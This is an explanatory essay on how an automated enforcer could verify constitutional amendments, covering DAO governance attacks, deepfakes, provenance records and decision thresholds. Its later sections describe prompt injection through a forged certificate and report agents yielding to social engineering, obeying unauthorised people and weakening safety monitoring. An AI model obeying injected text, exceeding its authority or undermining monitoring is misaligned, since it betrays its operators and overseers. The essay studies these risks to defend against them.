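Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. Members who deposited money received votes and could use them to change the code that ran the system. The same program counted the votes and installed the change, so it didn't need anyone to report an outside event. An emergency rule allowed a two-thirds majority to pass a proposal immediately if it was at least a day old.

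The attacker used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If he fails to repay, the whole transaction is cancelled as if it had never happened, so lenders need no security and will lend enormous sums to strangers. The attack of April 2022 went as follows:

1. On 16 April the attacker submitted a proposal whose code would transfer Beanstalk's funds to him. He submitted another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine.
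2. A day later he borrowed about $1 billion in other cryptocurrencies and converted it into tokens that Beanstalk accepted as deposits.
3. The deposits immediately gave him more than two-thirds of the votes. He voted for his proposal and invoked the emergency rule.
4. The program installed his code, which sent him all the deposits, including his own.
5. He repaid the loans and kept about $76 million.

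Everything after the first step happened in one transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million in total, more than the attacker's profit, partly because its currency collapsed.

The majority in the Beanstalk vote came from someone who had joined seconds earlier with borrowed money and left before the other members could react. An enforcer that tested only authenticity and procedure would still have accepted the result. Anyone can check that the proposal was a day old, that the votes for it exceeded two-thirds, and that the program executed exactly the code the proposal specified.

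### A changed text and a contested majority

Voters can also approve a text that someone later replaces. Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from, let its token holders vote on changes to its rules. In May 2023 they passed a proposal that its author described as nearly the same as an earlier one. The new proposal had an extra function that let him delete its code after the vote and put different code at the same address. Voters had approved the address, so the system ran the new code, which gave him 1.2 million votes, more than the roughly 700,000 genuine ones.

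The attacker withdrew 483,000 tokens that belonged to other voters, then proposed undoing the change, and the proposal passed. The original vote should have approved a hash of the code as well as its address, so that any replacement code would have failed the check. Ethereum, the blockchain on which Tornado Cash runs, closed this loophole in 2024 by restricting how programs can delete themselves.

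In July 2024, a trader known as Humpy and his allies won a vote at Compound, a lending system whose token holders control its funds, to move 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment scheme they had designed. They made the proposal openly, and two earlier attempts had failed. The vote was 682,191 to 633,636, and the winning side represented less than 7% of all the tokens in existence.

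Critics called the proposal an attack on Compound, while Humpy's side replied that it had followed the rules. Compound had precautions that Beanstalk lacked. It counted the tokens people held when voting began, which rules out voting with flash loans, and it waited two days before carrying out a decision. During those two days, the sides made a deal in which Humpy's group cancelled the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders.

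This case is harder for an enforcer than Beanstalk. Low turnout and a self-interested majority are common in lawful votes, and the losers often say the winners cheated. If the enforcer rejected every result that looked like a raid on the treasury, it would be judging policy. Compound's members could instead have required a higher turnout for large payments before anyone proposed one.

### Cardano's constitution

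Cardano, a blockchain launched in 2017, has something closer to a national constitution. Delegates approved a text at a convention in Buenos Aires and Nairobi in December 2024, and it took effect in February 2025 after an on-chain vote. The text is in ordinary English, and the chain stores its hash.

A program called the guardrails script enforces some of the rules. It checks proposals to spend from the common treasury or change technical settings. For example, it rejects proposals to set the maximum size of a block of transactions above 122,880 bytes. Other rules require judgement about questions such as whether engineers have tested a change enough. The constitution marks which rules the script can enforce and leaves the rest to people, including a constitutional committee that votes on whether proposals comply.

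Under the 2025 rules, an amendment goes through these steps:

1. The proposer puts down 100,000 ada, Cardano's currency, and submits the hash of the new text with a link to it.
2. Representatives vote for about a month. Each has as many votes as the ada that holders have delegated to them, and the amendment needs 75% of the votes, not counting abstentions.
3. Two-thirds of the constitutional committee must also approve. On a committee of seven, that means five members.
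4. The chain replaces the old hash with the new one at the start of a later five-day period.

An enforcer could verify all of this by itself, including the exact text, the votes and the moment of the change, which it could not do for any national constitution. It could not verify who owned the ada, whether an exchange had voted with its customers' coins, or whether someone had threatened a committee member. The committee can block an amendment that most holders want, but the holders' representatives and the operators who run the network can together replace its members without its consent.

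### Delays, earlier balances and vetoes

The simplest defence is a delay between a vote and its execution. Beanstalk's one-day wait came before the vote, when the attacker did not yet hold enough votes to alarm anyone. A delay after the vote lets people see what has passed and withdraw their money. Citizens cannot withdraw their share of a country, so they need a way to stop a bad amendment during the delay, and whoever can stop it gains a power that the voters do not have.

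Counting only the tokens people held before a proposal appeared would have defeated Beanstalk's attacker, because a flash loan lasts for only one transaction. This rule doesn't stop someone who buys tokens in advance or borrows them for longer, and it favours insiders who know a proposal is coming. It also lets people vote after they have sold their tokens, even though they will not bear the consequences.

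When Beanstalk reopened in August 2022, members voted off the chain and a group of keyholders carried out the results. This stopped borrowers from seizing the program by voting, but it let the keyholders ignore a vote or act without one. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, has a twelve-member security council, nine of whom can change its code immediately in an emergency. They can fix a dangerous fault before thieves exploit it, but they can also bypass the public vote and weeks of waiting that a change normally requires.

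UMA's *UMIP173* introduced a similar emergency route, which lets proposals bypass the token vote. An attacker who cannot afford 65% of the tokens might instead target the people who control this route.

A veto is safer than an emergency council's power to rewrite the rules, because someone who steals a veto can keep the old rules in force but can't write new ones. The enforcer's designers could let a council suspend a constitutional amendment for a fixed period, but not alter its text. The amendment would then take effect unless a court or a second vote had rejected it. A corrupt council could still delay a genuine amendment, but not indefinitely.

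### Who counts as a voter

Beanstalk's program defined a voter as anyone with a deposit at the moment of counting. The attacker met that definition, and the program applied it exactly. A better record of the vote would not have prevented the takeover, because the fault was in the rule that decided who could vote.

Governments can change an electorate too. Suppose the imaginary country has 10 million voters, of whom 4.5 million favour a longer presidential term and 5.5 million oppose it. A week before the referendum, the president gives citizenship to 1.5 million people abroad who depend on him for their pensions. The amendment passes by 6 million to 5.5 million. Every ballot is genuine, a hand count confirms the total, and a blockchain could have recorded the vote without error.

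The enforcer could prevent this by using the electoral roll from before the amendment was proposed, plus routine additions such as citizens who have since reached voting age. It would need its own copy of the roll, or at least a hash of it that opposition parties had also saved. Large changes to the roll could take effect only after the next general election.

That rule would protect an unfair electorate as well as a fair one. In Rhode Island in 1841, an enforcer that required the official roll would have rejected the reformers' constitution for the same reason that it rejected the president's new citizens.

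## Forged proclamations and machine readers

A blockchain can at least show an enforcer the exact text that voters approved. Without one, the enforcer may have to judge a video, a scan or a news report, all of which people can now fake easily. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake (a video fabricated with AI) appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their weapons. Three years earlier, many people in Gabon had dismissed their president's New Year address as a deepfake, although it was apparently genuine. An enforcer could likewise accept a forged proclamation (a false acceptance) or reject a genuine one (a false rejection).

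### Two presidents on video

Hackers put a still from the Zelensky video on the website of the TV channel Ukraine 24 and ran a surrender message in its on-air ticker. The clip also spread on Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the file on Telegram had a creation time only two hours before its upload. Minutes after the channel announced the hack, Zelensky posted his own video denying that he had surrendered. The big American platforms removed copies of the fake, but KHOU reported that different versions drew hundreds of thousands of views.

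WIRED's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022) says the rebuttal worked because the Ukrainian government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier, the fake was poor, with a face that didn't match its body, and Zelensky was famous and free to speak. In 2021, Myanmar's military government used a video in which a detained former minister appeared to say that he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader it had overthrown. His face and voice were distorted, and many people suspected a fake. Technical analysis did not settle the question, partly because of the video's low quality, and the minister, unlike Zelensky, could not speak freely about it. A usurper who imprisons the president can prevent a denial in the same way.

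President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and some people said he was dead. In his New Year video he looked rigid and blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019). A political rival called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and failed. They had cited the video as a sign that something was wrong with the president.

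That March, the forensics specialist Hany Farid thought something looked wrong in the video of Bongo, while the detection firm Deeptrace Labs did not think it was a deepfake. Neither would give a definite verdict. Later forensic analysis found no manipulation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019). MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

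An enforcer that knew for certain whether the video was genuine still would not have known who should govern Gabon, because a genuine video could show a president too ill to govern. Under Gabon's constitution, the president of the Senate takes over if the president is unfit to lead, and an election follows within 60 days. The prominent activist Marc Ona Essangui believed that the man in the video really was Bongo and that the government was hiding how ill he was.

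### What people can spot

Forgers can now produce video that people often mistake for real. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips, half of them real and half made by the AI video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% of the clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and they mistook fake clips for real ones about as often as the reverse. On average they predicted their own scores well, but overconfident participants were more inclined to call clips real.

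How a fake is made also affects how often people detect it. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips. They recognised 79% of the fakes animated from a still image but only 43% of those generated from a written description. They also mistook about a third of the real clips for fakes. Both experiments used scenes such as landscapes, cooking or old film footage. People may do better with a president whose face and voice they know, or worse if they badly want to believe the message.

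Voices and documents can also be forged. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice and obtained $243,000. Scanned seals are as easy to copy as the signatures on Colorado's audit reports, and an image generator can redraw either with small variations.

Vinogradov thinks people may overestimate the danger from AI-made identity documents. He tried several public image generators and found that their output looked plausible at first glance but lacked features that a document examiner would expect. For example, real cards use materials such as iridescent ink, and generators do not reproduce its grainy glitter. The test was qualitative and used selected examples. Its result is also more reassuring for a border guard holding a card than for an enforcer that receives a file,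 because an official PDF has no ink to examine.

People who know that forgeries are common may also reject genuine papers. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, participants wrongly called real receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3% of cases. Their reasons included creases, blurred parts and crooked text, which are normal in photographs of thermal paper. A genuine certificate that was badly scanned could look more suspicious than a clean forgery.

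### Detectors and newer generators

Automatic detectors have similar trouble with documents. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested nine existing detectors on 27,000 AI-made document images from 13 generation methods, mixed with real ones. Some of the fakes were entirely generated. In others, the generator had changed only an amount, a date or a key term. A forger would need only an edit of this kind to change a presidential term from five years to seven.

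The best detector was right 70.2% of the time on average. Eight of the nine detectors did about as well as guessing on documents generated by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The hardest test used files that had never been on paper and had been edited by Google's Nano-Banana-2. No existing detector scored above 51.1% on these, and one scored 17.5%. Fu and colleagues trained their own detector on documents, and it averaged 85.3% but scored exactly 50% on the same edited files.

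Detectors do worse on newer material because they learn from existing examples. A detector trained on the output of certain generators learns to recognize the traces they leave, such as faint regular patterns from the step that enlarges an image. A new generator leaves different traces, and nobody can train a detector on them until the generator exists. One detector in the study, set to accept 95% of genuine documents, caught 95% of the documents that a component of the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 had reconstructed. It caught only 58% of the documents that the newer FLUX.1 had almost completely redrawn, and 23% of those it had changed lightly.

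Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, which works poorly for documents because the traces cluster around the letters and the middle of the page may be blank. Ordinary copying can also remove the traces. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which many detectors fell to nearly 50% accuracy on images that had been saved as high-quality JPEGs.

A forger can also test his work before sending it. The same detector caught 59% of the fake documents across all the generators in that comparison and missed about 41%. If he has a copy of the detector and each new version has an independent 41% chance of passing, he has a 93% chance of getting at least one past it in five attempts. He can then send the enforcer only a version that passed. The enforcer has reason to look more closely at a document the detector flags, but passing is weak evidence that a document is genuine.

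### What a provenance record proves

The C2PA standard takes the opposite approach and tries to document where genuine material came from. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed it through a body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Suppose a reporter films the legislators' vote with a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera attaches a record to the video file. The record contains statements about the recording, such as the time and the camera model, and a hash of the video.
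2. The camera signs the record with a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the manufacturer.
3. When an editor trims the video, her software adds a second record that refers to the first and signs it with its own key.

The signature therefore usually belongs to a device or a program, not to the reporter or the legislature. It shows that a particular kind of camera produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign an accurate recording of a screen playing a fake. Cameras can also have faults, and in 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken.

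Many social networks and messaging apps drop the record when they save a smaller version of a video, and screenshots don't include it. If an app keeps the record but compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches. Some companies add an invisible watermark that links to a stored copy of the record, but this helps only if the watermark survives.

A missing record is weak evidence that a video is fake, because most genuine videos never had one or have lost it. Suppose 1,000 genuine clips and 100 fakes are in circulation, and only 50 clips, all genuine, still have a valid record. A clip picked at random has a 90.9% chance of being genuine, and a clip without a record has a 90.5% chance (950 of 1,050). A missing record would be much stronger evidence if the legislature signed every official recording and published the originals, because anyone could then compare an unsigned copy with them.

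### When the reader is a language model

An enforcer that used a language model to read the evidence would also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text in a document that the model mistakes for an instruction. This can happen because the model receives its operator's instructions and the document as one sequence of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but this training can fail. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, warn that instructions hidden in a document can make an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, leak private data. They argue that written warnings to the model cannot reliably prevent this once the agent has powerful tools.

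A forged certificate could include a line saying that a court has already confirmed the signatures and no further check is necessary. A human clerk would probably find the line odd, but a model might treat it as coming from its operator. Most systems can reduce this danger by treating everything in a document as information and never as an order. An enforcer can't do this completely, because a genuine amendment is an order to apply different rules.

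Searching the web for confirmation may only find the same forgery again. On the day of the Zelensky fake, a program that counted outlets would have found the surrender message on a national TV channel, its website, Telegram and VKontakte. AI can also turn one false certificate into hundreds of differently worded articles, which a search for copied sentences would not connect. The enforcer needs to trace each report to someone who saw the vote or the original document, and count those people instead of the pages.

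*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a test that offered attackers a $5,000 bounty to make an AI agent take actions it should have refused. Under a permissive policy, which left the decision largely to the model, social engineering succeeded 74.6% of the time. Social engineering includes any manipulation by persuasion or deceit, not just false claims of authority, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often models accept such claims. The paper also describes a 14-day experiment with six agents, some of which obeyed people who had no authority over them.

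An agent can misjudge its authority even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Taking the decision away from the model

Several recent proposals let a model request an action but leave the decision to a separate program with fixed rules. In Uchibeke's version, a digitally signed "passport" lists what an agent may do and within what limits. Each time the agent tries to act, the program checks that the passport is active, that it covers this kind of action, and that no rule forbids the details. If a check fails or the service is down, the action is blocked. No model takes part in the decision, so an attacker cannot persuade one to approve an action.

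Under a restrictive policy of this kind, none of 879 attacks succeeded. Uchibeke's company makes the system. A program that refused every request would also have stopped all 879 attacks, so the result is most useful alongside the share of legitimate requests that the policy allowed.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that several independent evaluators review a structured record of the proposed action, its context and the policy that permits it. The agent receives a temporary credential, limited to that action, only after they approve. The evaluators should be of different kinds, because one that applies the written policy perfectly may still rely on outdated facts.

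*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that ties together the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the policy. If the proof left out the request, someone could use permission for one action to carry out another, and if it left out the agent, a different agent could use the same proof. The prototype implements only part of the design, and the paper leaves open how to prove that an agent carried out the action it had permission for.

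For a constitutional amendment, the fixed program could work as follows:

1. The key holders sign one message that contains the hash of the new constitution, the hash of the one it replaces, and a serial number.
2. The program checks that the five-of-seven signature is valid, that the old hash matches the constitution in force, and that the serial number is the next in order. A genuine message from an earlier amendment would fail the last two checks.
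3. It opens a contest window and announces the proposed change.
4. If no valid challenge arrives, it replaces the stored text. The model can read that text but cannot change it.

If changing the constitution required signatures from enough key holders, a fake video that convinced the model would not be enough to change it. Overwhelming evidence of a genuine amendment would not be enough either if too few key holders could sign.

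The program would also have to check what the enforcer does. In the imaginary country, a model that wrongly treated the president's term as seven years could keep carrying out the president's orders in the sixth year, although the stored text still set it at five. This is a form of the problem that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández leave open. The program could prevent the most serious cases by refusing any order signed with a president's key after the stored term had ended.

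### Who writes the program's rules?

Somebody has to choose the keys, the threshold and the length of the contest window, and whoever can change them can amend the constitution without a vote. He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised the checking system. Uchibeke assumes that the signing keys are safe and that the surrounding software calls the check every time. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that wants to restrain its own agents, but much less so when the suspected forger is the government that runs the machines.

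If the president appoints the head of the agency that maintains the program, a routine software update could replace the five-of-seven rule with a single key held by an ally of the president. The program would then accept the next forged amendment signed with that key, and the forger would not need to deceive the program or any person.

The constitution could close this route by treating the program's rules as part of the amendment clause. Changing them would then require an amendment that took effect only after the next general election, like any other change to that clause. Repairs to security flaws can't wait that long, so the designers would need a quicker way to fix the code without changing the keys or the threshold. Opposition parties could hold copies of the approved code and compare its hash with that of the code in use. Secure hardware can produce a cryptographic proof of which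 program ran, but the proof does not show that the program's rules are fair.

Fixed rules also miss anything their writers left out, such as threats against the signers. A language model might detect news reports of such threats, so it could be allowed to request a delay but not to approve an amendment. Because false reports could also lead it to request delays, the program should limit how long each delay lasts and how many the model can request.

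## How much evidence to demand before accepting an amendment

Even after checking signatures, tally sheets and challenges, an enforcer will rarely be certain that an amendment is authentic, validly adopted and freely approved. Decision theory offers a rule for when the evidence is good enough to accept the amendment.

### The odds at which to accept

Let p be the probability that the amendment is genuine. Accepting it does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) times the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting it does harm only if it is genuine, so the expected cost of rejecting is p times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

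p / (1 − p) > cost of false acceptance / cost of false rejection.

If accepting a false amendment is 20 times as bad as rejecting a genuine one, the odds that the amendment is genuine must be better than 20 to 1 before the enforcer accepts it. That means a probability above 20/21, or about 95.2%.

Legal scholars have reasoned this way about trials since the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, describes a judge who considers a wrongful conviction exactly nineteen times as regrettable as a wrongful acquittal and so might require 95% certainty of guilt. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that various legal rules amount to asking whether the strength of the evidence exceeds a threshold.

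The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If one claimed amendment in five is genuine, the starting odds are 1 to 4. Raising them above 20 to 1 requires evidence that is more than 80 times as probable if the amendment is genuine as it is if the amendment is false.

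Suppose 200 of 1,000 claimed amendments are genuine, and the clerk's certificate reaches the enforcer in 90% of genuine cases and 9% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. The certificate then arrives for 180 genuine claims and 72 false ones, so a claim that has it is 71% likely to be genuine. Suppose also that signed votes from the legislators arrive at the same rates. If they are independent of the certificate, both records arrive for 162 genuine claims and only about 6 false ones. The combined likelihood ratio is 100, the probability rises to 96.2%, and the enforcer should accept. But if the second record is just a copy of the certificate, it arrives whenever the certificate does, so the probability stays at 71% and the enforcer should not accept.

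### Records that share a source

Most real records are only partly independent of one another. Suppose 5% of false claims come from someone who controls every source the enforcer consults, such as a president who has captured the clerk, the gazette and the state broadcaster. Then 40 of the 800 false claims will have complete records. Even if all 200 genuine claims do too, a claim with complete records is only 83% likely to be genuine. However many records the enforcer collects from these sources, they can't multiply the odds that a claim is genuine by more than 20. To multiply the odds by 80, the enforcer needs sources that a single forger could capture in at most 1.25% of false claims.

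A record from a rival is therefore usually worth more than another from the same ministry. Statements from people the amendment hurts are especially valuable. When Richard Nixon proposed counting Hawaii's votes for John F. Kennedy, he had no obvious reason to lie. Similarly, if the opposition's leaders confirm from a safe place that the president won a longer term fairly, the enforcer has much better evidence than the president's own officials could provide.

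### Where the starting probability comes from

The figure of one genuine claim in five was an assumption. The record of past amendments is an obvious place to look for a better one. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *The Constitutional Chronology* lists more than 3,500 new constitutions, amendments and other constitutional events since 1789. According to the project's *CCP Data*, the latest version runs through 2025. The project is confident that it has found nearly all the new constitutions but is less sure about amendments, which are often poorly documented.

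In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, Tsebelis used the project's data on 103 democracies and asked experts to grade the importance of each amendment. On average, a country amended its constitution in 25.3% of its democratic years, made at least one significant change in 11.7%, and transformed some part of the constitution in 4.3%.

Averages like these hide large differences between countries. India's amendment rate is more than ten times Spain's, although their amendment rules are about equally strict (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2024). Their paper, *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, finds that strict rules make amendments rarer, while political trust and civic activism make them more common. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) argues that a country's "amendment culture", measured by how often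 it amended its previous constitution, predicts change better than the rule does. Tsebelis disagrees, but on either view an enforcer should start from its own country's amendment history.

Countries also replace their constitutions outright. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) reports that only half last more than nineteen years. An enforcer built to last for centuries will therefore probably receive a new constitution at some point, perhaps one that the old one's amendment clause does not provide for, as in Rhode Island.

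The larger problem is that these data count adopted amendments, while the enforcer needs to know what share of the claims it receives are genuine. That also depends on how many false claims it receives, which nobody has counted. If significant amendments happen in 11.7% of years and a false claim of one arrives in 1% of years, about 92% of claims are genuine. If hobbyists send the enforcer a thousand crude forgeries a year, almost none are genuine. The enforcer should discard every claim without a valid signature and estimate the starting probability for those that remain, without counting the signature again as evidence.

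Past rates are also unreliable because forgers can respond to them. Suppose 97% of signed claims have been genuine. The odds are then 32 to 1, and an enforcer with a threshold of 20 to 1 would accept the next signed claim without other evidence. A forger who knows this needs only a stolen key. If the enforcer demands less evidence for technical amendments because they are usually genuine, the forger can hide a longer presidential term in one. He can also wait until a real vote is due, when a claim seems most plausible.

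Lawyers have long debated a similar case, in which a bus injures someone and the only evidence against a company is that it runs 80% of the buses in town. Shaviro observes that a ruling against the company would seem to minimise the risk of error, but some courts refuse to rule on such evidence alone. An enforcer has a further reason to refuse, because a forger, unlike the bus company, can choose a target by studying the enforcer's statistics. The enforcer should therefore require some minimum of evidence about the particular vote, however good the country's record has been.

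### What each mistake costs

A false acceptance may disable every later check, as when a forger changes the amendment clause or the trusted keys. An honest mistake can do the same. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport explained a method of keeping computers in agreement by describing an imaginary parliament on the Greek island of Paxos. In a passage quoted in lecture slides on *Constitutional Consensus for Democratic Governance*, a decree meant to honour drowned sailors instead made them the only members of parliament, because of a scribe's error. Nobody could then pass a decree to correct the mistake, and government stopped.

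A false rejection binds people to rules they have validly repealed. If an enforcer had rejected the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920 because Tennessee's legislature had broken its own rules, it would have kept many American women from voting. A false rejection can also lead to more, since an enforcer that wrongly rejects an amendment replacing its trusted keys will reject every later amendment signed with the new keys.

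Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021) describe how amendment rules can be too easy or too hard to change. If a simple majority can change the voting threshold, three-fifths of the voters can lower a two-thirds requirement to three-fifths and then pass what they want. If the threshold is too hard to change, people may revolt. An enforcer that demands too much evidence also makes rules too hard to change, although nobody voted for that added difficulty.

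The harms are hard to quantify, so *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) suggests comparing worst cases, adapting an idea of the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. It would make a rule especially hard to change if the worst result of leaving it open to amendment is worse than the worst result of rigidity and delay. The people harmed by leaving a rule open are typically absent or not yet born, so they cannot object when it changes. Comparing worst cases works well for the amendment clause and the trusted keys, but it is less helpful when both worst cases are catastrophic, as they may be for a president's term.

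The ratios below are illustrative, but they show how much the required evidence depends on the amendment. The last column assumes that one claim in five is genuine.

| Amendment | Cost of false acceptance to false rejection | Probability needed | Evidence must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lengthen the sitting president's term** | 20 to 1 | 95.2% | 80 |
| **Abolish the enforcer permanently** | 5 to 1 | 83.3% | 20 |
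| **Restore a group's right to vote** | 1 to 2 | 33.3% | 2 |
| **Switch the enforcer off, with a restart possible** | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 0.4 |

The ratio for the president's term is high because he can use two extra years to make sure nobody ever reverses the amendment. If the enforcer wrongly rejects it, voters lose a president they wanted to keep, but they can elect an ally of his and amend the constitution again.

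For the right to vote, the low ratio reflects the view that turning away 50,000 eligible voters is worse than admitting 50,000 ineligible ones. But that depends on who is admitted. If they are the president's new citizens abroad, from the earlier example of a packed electorate, wrongly accepting the amendment could decide the next referendum. The enforcer therefore has to judge an amendment by its effects, whatever its title. If a package contains several changes, the whole package should have to meet the strictest standard that applies to any of them.

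A shutdown order is unusual in that people may give it because the enforcer has gone wrong. If so, the enforcer's estimate that the order is probably forged may be part of the fault. This is a good reason for the very low threshold in the table. At 0.4, the enforcer would switch off even if the evidence pointed somewhat towards forgery. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly lets the model object to oversight or correction through legitimate channels, but not resist by lying, sabotage or trying to copy itself elsewhere.

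A president trying to usurp power might forge a shutdown order before doing anything else, so the shutdown should be useless to him. If the enforcer controls payments from the treasury, for example, switching it off should transfer that control to the courts or an independent auditor. He would then have disabled the enforcer without gaining its powers, and the constitution would still be in force.

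The founders should set these ratios in advance. An enforcer that chose them case by case could justify almost any decision.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists draw a similar distinction, between safety and liveness, when they design systems in which many machines must agree on a single record. Safety means that nothing wrong ever happens, which here means that the enforcer never accepts an invalid amendment. Liveness means that something good eventually happens. Here it requires the enforcer to eventually accept every valid amendment, so an enforcer that rejects everything is safe but lacks liveness.

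*Constitutional Consensus for Democratic Governance* (Keidar, Lewis-Pye et al., 2025) describes a system that lets online communities amend their own constitution. Members can amend three parts of it: the list of members, the share of them that must agree, and the time to wait for messages. An amendment needs votes from enough members, each signed with the member's own key.

Suppose seven of ten members must sign an amendment for it to pass. Any two groups of seven share at least four members. If no more than three members are dishonest, at least one of those four is honest and will not sign two conflicting amendments, so the two cannot both pass (safety). If the three dishonest members refuse to answer, the other seven can still pass an amendment (liveness), but if four members are silent, nothing can pass.

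Raising the requirement to nine of ten members makes conflicting amendments harder to pass, because any two groups of nine share at least eight members. But two silent members can then block any amendment. Similarly, an enforcer that demands more records before accepting an amendment makes conflicting amendments harder to pass, but missing records can more easily block a legitimate one.

Liveness is harder to define than safety. Chand and Liu (2020), in *What's Live?*, compared more than 30 methods of reaching agreement and found that they all use the same definition of safety but many different definitions of liveness. Impossibility results also limit what any method can guarantee when messages may be late. Keidar and colleagues' method guarantees only that a valid amendment will "eventually" enter the record, provided that fewer than a third of members are faulty and the network at some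 point starts delivering messages on time. An enforcer could meet that guarantee and still accept an amendment forty years late, so a constitution also needs deadlines.

Like on-chain voting, their system largely avoids the oracle problem, since the signed votes are themselves the amendment. This relies on members knowing one another's identities. The system also guards against the mistake on Paxos, where drowned sailors were made members, by requiring new members to agree to join.

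The system uses the h-rule for changes to the share of members that must agree: a change has to meet the current threshold or the proposed one, whichever is higher. Raising the requirement from two-thirds to three-quarters therefore takes three-quarters of the members, and so does lowering it again. This rule would stop the three-fifths majority in Talmon and Shapiro's example. It would not have stopped El Salvador's faster amendment route, which passed almost unanimously, because the h-rule covers only the size of the majority and not the need for a second Assembly.

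### Delay and who gains from it

An enforcer can also wait. With only the clerk's certificate, the amendment in the first example was 71% likely to be genuine. Accepting it would do an expected harm of 5.7 (0.286 × 20) and rejecting it 0.71. If three months of inquiry would settle the question, and waiting that long for a genuine amendment does a tenth of the harm of rejecting it, the expected harm of waiting is only 0.07. Waiting can even do no harm. If the legislature lengthens the president's term during his second year, the enforcer doesn't have to decide until the end of his fifth. But delay usually helps someone, who may try to prolong it.

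**Contest windows.** Silence during a contest window, such as the 30-day wait for a new root key, is evidence that an amendment is genuine only if people could have objected. Suppose a false amendment would draw a well-supported challenge 90% of the time and a genuine one 20% of the time. Silence is then eight times as likely under a genuine amendment (80% against 10%). If the president has closed the courts and jailed his opponents, silence may be equally likely either way, in which case it is not evidence. The old rule stays in force during the window, so the delay benefits whoever that rule favours. A president whose term the amendment would shorten gains from every extra week, but one seeking a longer term loses nothing if the window closes before his current term ends.

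**Provisional effect.** The enforcer can apply an amendment at once and undo it later if it proves false. This works well for an amendment that restores the right to vote, because officials can keep the disputed ballots in separate envelopes and count them only if the amendment is confirmed. But the amendment's supporters then gain from delay, instead of its opponents. Provisional effect is therefore dangerous for an amendment that lengthens the presidential term, because a provisional president can use his office to influence the inquiry.

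*Legitimacy of collective decisions* (2023) analyses a voting system that announces everyone's votes and the provisional winner, then holds a second vote to confirm the result. Under a unanimity rule, everyone must take part to confirm the proposal, but one person is enough to confirm the existing rule. The paper proves that this system produces the right result when voters act strategically, but publishing the votes would let a coercer see who had disobeyed him.

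Greece requires two parliamentary stages with a general election between them. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) reports that Greeks normally vote on other matters, so the election lengthens the process without testing opinion on the amendment. This weakens the case, drawn from the El Salvador example, for relying on a general election to check a new amendment clause. A separate referendum would be a better test, though it adds little evidence if the same threats affect both votes. The delay between votes gives opponents of the amendment another campaign, but it also gives governments time to change the electorate.

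In the disputed sixth year, the enforcer could partially comply by carrying out the president's routine orders, such as paying hospitals, but refusing to let him appoint judges, dissolve the legislature or change the electoral roll. He would still gain from delay, though less than under full acceptance. The enforcer should not apply only the uncontroversial parts of a package of amendments. Russians voted on the 2020 amendments as a single package, so applying only some of them would create a constitution that nobody had voted for.

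The enforcer could refer the question to a court or panel, where people can question witnesses and notice things that the designers did not foresee. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) simulated a process for amending an AI model's constitution. The process withstood bad actors making up half of the citizens, assuming that three-quarters of the deliberative body meant well. A usurper would therefore try to capture the court or panel. A panel also needs a deadline, because otherwise anyone who can keep enough members from attending can postpone the decision indefinitely.

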